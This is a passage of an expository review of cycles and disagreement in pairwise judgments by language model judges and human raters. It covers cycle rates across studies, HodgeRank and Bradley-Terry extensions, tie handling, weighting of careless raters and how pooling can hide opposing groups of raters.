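Several recent papers count cycles in the choices of language model judges. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) have four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tests three models on long answers to questions. Before counting cycles, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) removes all pairs in which the judge changed its choice when the two summaries were swapped. *Close and Sort* (2026) looks for cycles in the majority choices of language model judges.

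| Study | What was compared | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| *JEV versus LLMs* | 80 responses, one judge | 0.8% of triples |
| Gupta and Kumar | Coherence of summaries, four judges | 0.8% to 4.1% of triples |
| *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* | Summaries, order-sensitive pairs removed | At most 1.7% of remaining triples |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Long answers, three judges | 4.7% (GPT-4o), 12.2% (Llama-4), 15.3% (Gemini-2.5) |
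| *Close and Sort* | 3,600 sets of majority choices | 34.7% of sets contain a cycle |

The figures differ partly because the studies count different things. A set of majority choices contains many triples, so the chance that at least one is a cycle is much higher than the rate per triple. *LFQA-HP-1M* treats a triple as untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because the third then can't complete a cycle. Leaving out such triples raises the rate. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines inconsistency more broadly and also counts cases where a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal, but not A and C.

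Low averages can hide serious problems with particular items. In Gupta and Kumar's study, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle when the models judged coherence, and up to two-thirds did when they judged fluency. For one document, Mistral-Small-3.1's choices formed cycles in 30% of triples, more than the 25% expected from random choices. Gupta and Kumar tried to repair the rankings by reversing as few choices as possible. This improved agreement with human rankings for one judge, reduced it for another and made no difference for the other two.

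Order effects cause some of these cycles, but the low rate after removing order-sensitive pairs doesn't show how many. Close texts are the most affected by order and also produce the most cycles, so removing the order-sensitive pairs also removes the hardest comparisons. It can also leave very little data. One judge had no cycles in its remaining 117 triples, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

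In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo's choices generally became less consistent as the compared models became more similar in performance. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was less consistent throughout. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that changing the prompt helped only a little and proposes cleaning the judge's training data instead. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 are well behind today's strongest models, so current judges may produce fewer cycles.

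A judge whose choices contain few cycles doesn't necessarily give a stable ranking. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should get help first. Llama's choices contained the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but Qwen's rankings changed the least when the researchers repeated the process with different samples of pairs.

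Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as they added items. Under a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced items, the share should fall steeply, so they conclude that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry pattern. But they varied the number of items by drawing random subsets from the same data, and the average share of cyclic triples in a random subset doesn't depend on the subset's size. They would therefore have found about the same share at every size even if the Bradley-Terry model were correct.

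### Several consistent orders inside one model

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a language model's cycles could come from a mixture of consistent rankings, as a person's can. Seven models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models saw four wordings of each question and both orders of the items.

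In nearly all cases, violations of strong stochastic transitivity were larger than a single ranking with the same amount of noise on every item could explain. This was also true within a single wording and order of the options. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

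Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores. For most combinations of language model and task, the mixture predicted choices on pairs not used in the fitting at least as well as a single set of scores did. The researchers suggest that a language model contains a "parliament of thoughts", with different perspectives absorbed from its training data.

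The factual tasks are a reason to be careful with this idea. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orders and 41st in the most common one. Cities have a correct order by population, so these orders reflect confusion about Denver rather than different values. Chawla and colleagues recognise this, and concede that their model can't distinguish several orders from errors that are correlated across items. A model judge whose choices about manipulation form cycles may be applying several definitions of manipulation or repeating the same mistakes.

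### Asking narrower questions

The simplest remedy is to split the question. In the example with three replies, raters could say which reply applies more pressure, which omits more facts and which invents more credentials. The replies have a clear order on each question, so the cycle disappears.

Splitting the broad question into three, one for each feature, triples the number of comparisons. If the study needs an overall score, someone still has to decide how much each feature counts, a decision each rater made in their own way when answering the broad question. A weighted sum of the three scores can't produce a cycle, but the weights determine which reply comes out worst. Splitting also doesn't help if the cycles come from carelessness or from replies that are nearly equal.

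### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Researchers who already have the comparisons can measure how much of the pattern a ranking explains. HodgeRank, which *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced, splits the results into a part that scores can reproduce and a part that runs in circles. Suppose 20 raters judge each pair of replies:

| Pair | Raters who agree | Log-odds | Rankable part | Cyclic part |
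|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 15 of 20 | 1.10 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| B over C | 12 of 20 | 0.41 | −0.16 | 0.57 |
| C over A | 11 of 20 | 0.20 | −0.37 | 0.57 |

If one score per reply could reproduce these choices, the three log-odds would add up to 0, because the differences between scores cancel around a loop. They add up to 1.70. Dividing this equally gives each pair a cyclic part of 0.57. Subtracting that part from each log-odds leaves differences that scores can reproduce. The scores are 0.30 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.23 for B.

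The resulting ranking puts C above B, although 12 of 20 raters chose B over C. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same order, but HodgeRank also measures how well the scores fit the choices. Here the scores account for only 31% of the sum of the squared log-odds, and the cyclic part accounts for the other 69%.

Small samples can create a cyclic part by chance. With 20 raters per pair, the sum of the three log-odds typically varies by about 0.8, so 1.70 is only modest evidence of a real cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, give a formal test of whether one score per item is enough. They also note that a cyclic part doesn't always produce a visible cycle. If the differences between scores are large enough, the better item still wins every pair, and the cyclic part distorts only the distances.

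When some pairs are missing, HodgeRank can also detect inconsistency in loops of more than three items. If raters compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, but never A with C or B with D, their choices can run in a circle even though no three items have all been compared with each other. Researchers call this inconsistency the harmonic part. More comparisons across the loop would show where the contradiction lies.

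### Giving each item more than one score

HodgeRank measures a cycle but doesn't predict one from the items' properties. A model can do this if each item has two further numbers, u and v, in addition to its score:

log-odds of item 1 over item 2 = (S₁ − S₂) + (u₁v₂ − u₂v₁)

If replies A, B and C have the same score S, and their (u, v) values are (0.89, 0), (−0.45, 0.77) and (−0.45, −0.77) respectively, the model predicts that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about two-thirds of the time. The three points are equally spaced around a circle, and each reply beats the next one along.

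*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbot training by adding a cyclic part to an ordinary reward model. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds HodgeRank's cyclic part to the Bradley-Terry model.

Estimating the extra numbers takes more data, since 100 replies now have 300 values instead of 100. The extra numbers can also fit noise. *Close and Sort* approximates the judges' choices with two numbers per item, which captures 84% of the variation in the sets that contain a cycle. But only 103 of those 1,249 sets still have a cycle in the approximation, which suggests that most of the original cycles depended on small details of the data, such as narrow majorities.

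A model with several scores may also fail to identify one reply as the most manipulative. A developer who has to choose one chatbot still needs a rule for breaking the circle, and different rules can lead to different choices.

### What ratings would hide

A rater who gives each reply one number can't produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order. If the three raters in the first example each scored the reply they found most manipulative 3, the next 2 and the last 1, every reply would average 2, and their disagreement would be visible only in the individual ratings.

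The rater who counts features could reasonably give all three replies the same rating, because each is worst on one feature, in the middle on another and mildest on the third. Tversky expected people to judge items as wholes when they see them one at a time, and to compare them feature by feature when the features appear side by side. A cycle can therefore show that "more manipulative" means different things in different pairs, which equal ratings would hide by making the replies look alike.

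To find out why a cycle occurred, researchers need the same people to judge all three pairs. If each person's choices are consistent, the cycle comes from disagreement between raters. If individuals produce cycles, repeating the questions helps separate the causes. A person who compares features in a fixed way will repeat the same cycle, while a careless one will often break or reverse it. Studies that give each rater only one of the three pairs can't distinguish these causes. Having a few raters judge all three pairs twice would take only six comparisons each.

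## Raters who disagree about which chatbot reply is better

If half the raters pick reply A and half pick reply B, the replies may be equally good, some raters may be guessing, or the raters may want different things from a chatbot. The percentages are the same in each case, but a developer should respond to each one differently.

### Low agreement in one study, high agreement in another

*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026) tested whether a booking assistant satisfies users more when it adapts to their personality. Language models played both the user and the assistant in conversations about hotels and restaurants. The assistant received either no information about the simulated user's personality, instructions to adapt to it during the conversation, or a label and description of it. Online annotators read 175 pairs of conversations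 and chose the assistant that the user would probably find more satisfying, or answered "about the same". Two annotators judged each pair.

The annotators gave the same answer for only 47% of pairs (Cohen's kappa of 0.19). When both picked a side, they agreed 65% of the time (kappa of 0.30).

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, reports much higher agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67. Raters read a conversation with a distressed person and compared two possible final replies written by people or language models. Five raters judged each pair, and the average agreement between raters was 79.5%.

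The paper gives conflicting accounts of how many raters took part, whether they saw the scoring criteria and whether they could call a tie. Its figures suggest that ties were allowed. If the raw agreement and kappa it reports come from the same judgments, they imply a chance agreement of about 37%. That is consistent with 17% of answers being ties, as the paper reports in one place. Without ties, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa would be only 0.59.

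The booking conversations were probably much closer in quality than the emotional-support replies. Both conversations in a pair came from the same model and the same type of user, and differed only in what the assistant knew about the user's personality. Model judges preferred the adapting assistant to the uninformed one by only 60% to 35%. On the *HEART* leaderboard, win rates ranged from 11% for replies from the original dataset to 86% for GPT-5. Even a modest difference in closeness affects how often raters agree. If every rater picks the better item 78% of the time, two raters agree on 66% of pairs. If every rater picks it 88% of the time, they agree on 79%.

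The booking task was also harder because annotators had to read whole conversations and guess what someone else would like, while the emotional-support raters compared two short replies to the same conversation. *HEART* also excluded raters who failed at least half of its quality checks. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each difference contributed.

Ties account for much of the disagreement in the booking study. The published percentages imply that the annotators disagreed on 92 pairs. On 54 of these, one annotator answered "about the same" and the other picked a side. On the other 38, they picked opposite sides. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern for five people who compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other did not. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average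 kappa of 0.68.

### Three causes of a split vote

One comparison from each rater isn't enough to separate close replies, careless raters and different standards. Repeated questions and each rater's other choices can help:

| Cause | Same rater asked again | Same rater on clear-cut pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The replies are close | Often changes the answer | Usually picks the expected reply |
| The rater is careless | Often changes the answer | Often picks the wrong reply |
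| Raters hold different standards | Usually gives the same answer | Follows their own standard |

The causes of disagreement can also occur together. A rater who dislikes flattery may still hesitate between two equally flattering replies, and may stop reading carefully after an hour.

### Why split votes can be useful

When two replies are close, a split vote is the correct result because it places them near each other on the scale. Forcing raters to discuss the pair until they all agree would remove the evidence that the replies are close.

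In *Word Affect Intensities*, Mohammad (2017) used best-worst scaling to score the emotional intensity of words. He told raters who found two words equally intense to pick either one, so he expected them to disagree about words of similar intensity. He therefore measured how reproducible the scores were rather than how often raters agreed. Split-half reliability was above 0.9 for anger, fear, joy and sadness.

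Two raters can agree barely more often than chance even when the raters' combined judgments are reliable. Suppose the share of raters who pick the first reply varies from pair to pair around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Two raters will agree on only 52% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. But if 200 raters judge every pair and an analyst randomly splits them into two halves, the shares from the two halves will correlate at about 0.81.

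Glenn and colleagues found a similar contrast in their study of workplace bias. The four linguists' labels for the type of bias had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.32, while their best-worst scores for its strength had a split-half reliability of 0.84. The labels and scores measured different things, so the contrast doesn't show that best-worst scaling made the linguists agree.

### How pooling can hide two opposing groups

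Suppose reply A pressures the user and reply B leaves out important facts. Half of the raters care most about pressure and pick A as more manipulative 90% of the time. The other half care most about missing facts and pick A only 10% of the time. The pooled result is

0.5 · 90% + 0.5 · 10% = 50%

Two identical replies would get the same result, although here almost every rater sees a clear difference.

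Split-half reliability doesn't reveal when raters are split about evenly between two groups with opposite preferences. Each random half of the raters has about the same mix of the two groups, so both halves give a result near 50%, which is reproducible but describes neither group.

Pooling can also go wrong when one group feels more strongly than the other. Suppose 70% of raters find A slightly more manipulative, by 1 point on the log-odds scale, and 30% find B far more manipulative, by 4 points. Raters will pick A as more manipulative 52% of the time, but the average difference is half a point toward B. Strong views count for less in the pooled choices than in the average because a rater's probability of picking B can't exceed 100%.

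Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how to rank chatbots by average usefulness when users disagree. With one comparison per user, even an unlimited number of users may not be enough to find the best chatbot. The number of repeated comparisons needed from each user on the same task grows slowly as the smallest gap in average usefulness shrinks, with the logarithm of 1 divided by that gap. Their result assumes that a given difference in usefulness makes every user equally consistent in their choices. But a user who always picks the shorter reply may be following a simple rule and not care very much, and under this model those choices would count as a strong preference.

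### Asking the same rater again

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two options reveal only the average preference. A 50% split is compatible with random answers, a lasting division between raters, or ties that the form did not let them report. They also show how to measure the lasting division:

lasting disagreement = disagreement between raters − disagreement within raters

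In the example with two opposing groups, two randomly chosen raters disagree 50% of the time. A single rater who judges the pair twice changes their answer 18% of the time (2 · 0.9 · 0.1), so lasting differences between raters account for the other 32 percentage points. If the replies are identical and everyone picks at random, both figures are 50%, and lasting differences account for none of the disagreement. If 20 raters judge the pair twice, we expect about four to change their answer in the first case and ten in the second, which is usually a big enough difference to notice.

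The calculation assumes that raters judge the pair afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer, they will seem too consistent, and the lasting disagreement will look too large. A rater who always clicks the left-hand reply will also seem too consistent, unless the researcher swaps the replies the second time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters saw some pairs again after a long delay and in the opposite order. The study also included pairs of identical replies to check whether raters were paying attention.

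To tell careless rating from a close choice, researchers need pairs with an obvious answer, such as one where only one reply is blatantly insulting. A careful rater will hesitate over a close pair but should rarely get an obvious one wrong. Asking raters to judge the same pair again isn't enough, because both carelessness and close choices lead people to change their answers.

### Letting raters call a tie

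Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model adds ties as a possible answer. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* applies it to judgments of paintings. If two items have strengths γ₁ and γ₂,

P(tie) = ν√(γ₁γ₂) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + ν√(γ₁γ₂))

The parameter ν measures how readily raters call ties. If ν is 0.5, they call a tie 20% of the time when the two replies are equal in strength and 13% of the time when one has nine times the strength of the other.

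Those figures also show why a tie option can't replace repeated questions. In the example with two opposing groups, one group favours A and the other favours B, each with strengths of 9 to 1, so both call ties 13% of the time. Identical replies would produce ties 20% of the time, and a small study could easily miss the difference.

Raters also differ in how readily they call a tie. Among the experts who judged paintings, tie rates ranged from 0% to 26%. In the booking study, annotators answered "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while two model judges gave that answer for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. A tie option therefore brings back differences in raters' thresholds, much like differences in severity on a rating scale. An analyst can estimate a separate tie parameter ν for each rater, but only if each one has judged enough pairs.

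The annotators in the booking study also barely agreed on which pairs were ties. Both called a tie on 12 pairs, compared with about nine expected by chance. Dropping ties raises agreement but removes many of the hardest pairs. The 65% figure covers only the pairs on which both annotators had a preference.

### Giving careless raters less weight

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each rater sometimes judges carefully and sometimes guesses:

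P(rater picks item 1) = q · γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂) + (1 − q) / 2

Here q is the share of that rater's choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. If careful raters pick item 1 90% of the time, a rater with a q of 0.6 picks it 74% of the time. The software estimates q for each rater together with the items' scores, and gives more weight to choices from raters with a high q.

Aczel and colleagues tested this on comparisons of compressed images by raters who had not passed a vision and display check. In repeated random samples of raters, their method found the best compression system 61% of the time, compared with 24% for a similar model without q. But the full rankings hardly improved. Their correlation with the reference ranking was 0.843 with q and 0.837 without it. The method needs several raters and many comparisons from each, and with little data it did about as well as the simpler model. Aczel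 and Theis worked for a company that sells such evaluations and paid for the image study.

Another approach gives each rater a precision instead of a share of guesses. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models in which the precision g multiplies the difference between two scores:

P(rater picks item 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−g(S₁ − S₂))

The two approaches describe different kinds of poor rater. When two replies are 1 point apart, a rater who sometimes guesses (q = 0.6) and an imprecise rater (g = 0.6) both pick the better one about 64% of the time. When the replies are 5 points apart, the rater who sometimes guesses picks the better one only 80% of the time, and the imprecise rater 95%. Clear-cut pairs therefore also help to distinguish inattention from difficulty in seeing small differences.

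Both approaches assume that all raters share one scale, so they can treat raters with an unusual standard as careless. Suppose 60% of raters care about pressure, 40% care about missing facts, and the two groups disagree on every pair as strongly as they do about A and B. Pooled together, the raters choose A 58% of the time. A model with q can fit the choices better by treating the smaller group as guessing, but this moves the estimate for A close to 90% and makes the ranking look much clearer by ignoring 40% of the raters.

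Aczel and colleagues found that raters who agreed more with the final ranking got higher estimates of q. They treat this as evidence that the method finds reliable raters, but the same pattern would appear if the method were discounting raters who consistently held a minority view. Some raters in their unscreened group disagreed with the final ranking more than half the time, which random guessing doesn't easily explain. They may have misunderstood the task or preferred different images. Repeating pairs would show whether their choices were consistent.

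### Giving each group its own scores

If raters have different standards, an analyst can give each group a separate set of scores:

P(a rater in group g picks item 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁g − S₂g))

In the example with two equal groups, A scores 2.2 points higher than B in one group and 2.2 points lower in the other. The analyst can report both results or decide openly how much weight to give each group.

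The simplest way to form groups is to ask raters about their age, expertise or other background before they start. Each group then needs enough comparisons to estimate its own scale. Hierarchical models help when data are limited by pulling the estimates for small groups or individuals towards the overall average. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a hierarchical model for clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare, with separate parameters for each clinician.

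If raters' standards don't depend on their background, background questions won't help to group them. A mixture model can find groups from the choices alone, as Chawla and colleagues did for the different orders inside a language model, but it needs many comparisons per rater. Suppose people judge ten pairs in which one reply uses pressure and the other omits facts. If there are two groups with different standards, people in one will pick the pressuring reply about nine times, and people in the other about once. If the replies were equally manipulative and everyone guessed, most people would pick it four to six times. With only one answer per person, these two cases look the same.

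Separate scales for each group also have separate zero points. They can show that two groups rank A and B in opposite orders, but not whether one group finds chatbots more manipulative in general.

### Who disagrees about chatbot replies

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared people's preferences among chatbots by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and found that preferences differed most by age. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older people than among younger ones. People aged 55 and over also called more ties than people aged 18 to 34 (12.5% versus 9.7%). A single ranking would hide these differences. However, a difference between age groups' average preferences doesn't mean that age explains most disagreements between individuals.

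Expertise may matter too. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, each with answers from two crowd workers and two experts. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. In 2,885 comparisons, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these.

This figure doesn't prove that experts and crowd workers have different standards. Suppose four raters share one standard and each picks the better reply 80% of the time. If we divide them into two pairs and keep only the cases where the raters within each pair agree, the two pairs will still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. A better test would also compare two randomly chosen pairs of experts, which would take at least four experts per comparison.

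Stronger evidence is that three model judges all agreed with crowd workers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with experts. Noisier expert labels could produce this gap, but Jha doubts this explanation because the gap was smaller for judges less sensitive to the order of the replies.

Disagreement over individual replies often had little effect on the ranking of chatbots. Both groups put the six models in the same order, but Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching groups would change the order of ten similarly spread models. A company choosing among six chatbots might safely use either group, but one that trains a model on the individual choices would teach it different preferences depending on the group.

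Many datasets can't be used to answer such questions. Aiyer and Shao point out that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Jha considered two other datasets but couldn't use them because they had only one person per conversation or did not record who gave each answer.

### Experts who judged the same paintings both ways

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* had the same people rate and compare the same items. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, judged 150 paintings on five properties. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 and could look at reference paintings that showed what each score meant. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs in each category.

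The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 if the rankings show no agreement and 1 if they are identical. W averaged 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons than for ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and property. In a second calculation, reported in the appendix, it was higher for comparisons in all 15, and the average difference was more than twice as large.

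In this second calculation, the gain was largest for overall quality (0.28) and artistic conception (0.26), and smallest for coloration (0.18). The researchers link larger gains to vaguer criteria. This is plausible, because two experts can agree that one painting has a stronger mood than another without agreeing on whether either deserves a 4. But the researchers did not measure how vague each criterion was, and five properties are too few to establish a pattern.

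Part of the advantage of comparisons comes from the amount of data. Each expert's ranking was based on about 24 comparisons per painting in one format and a single rating per painting in the other. When the researchers turned the ratings into choices between the same pairs of paintings, the gap narrowed to a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37 for comparisons and 0.31 for ratings, and comparisons did better in 12 of the 15 combinations. By Kendall's tau, another measure of how similar two rankings are, pairs of experts agreed almost equally well in both formats (0.55 and 0.53). The comparisons took the experts about 108 hours in total, and the ratings took seven.

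### Does comparison remove disagreement or hide it?

Comparison removes disagreement about where items belong on a scale, but not differences in what people value. The painting experts seem to have had such differences. They were unanimous on 42% of pairs, and at least four of the five agreed on 66%. These figures imply that two experts disagreed, on average, on 30% to 37% of judgments. When the experts saw some pairs again, even the least consistent one changed only 22% of their answers. The disagreement that inconsistency doesn't explain probably reflects lasting differences in taste. However, some pairs were repeated after only ten others, so the experts may have remembered their first answers.

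Comparisons can make it easier to find raters who apply different standards, because a rater's overall severity can't explain which reply they choose. This works only if researchers keep each rater's answers and repeat some of the questions. With one anonymous choice per rater, a comparison can hide a division that ratings would reveal. Suppose half of the raters give reply A an 8 for manipulation and reply B a 2, and the other half do the reverse. Both replies average 5, but the individual ratings show that nobody thinks they are similar. If the same raters only choose the more manipulative reply, they split evenly, and researchers could easily conclude that the raters see little difference between the two.

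Asking raters how much worse one reply is would help show whether they disagree strongly or see little difference between the replies. Two opposing groups would mostly call different replies "much worse", while raters who saw little difference would answer "slightly worse" or call a tie.
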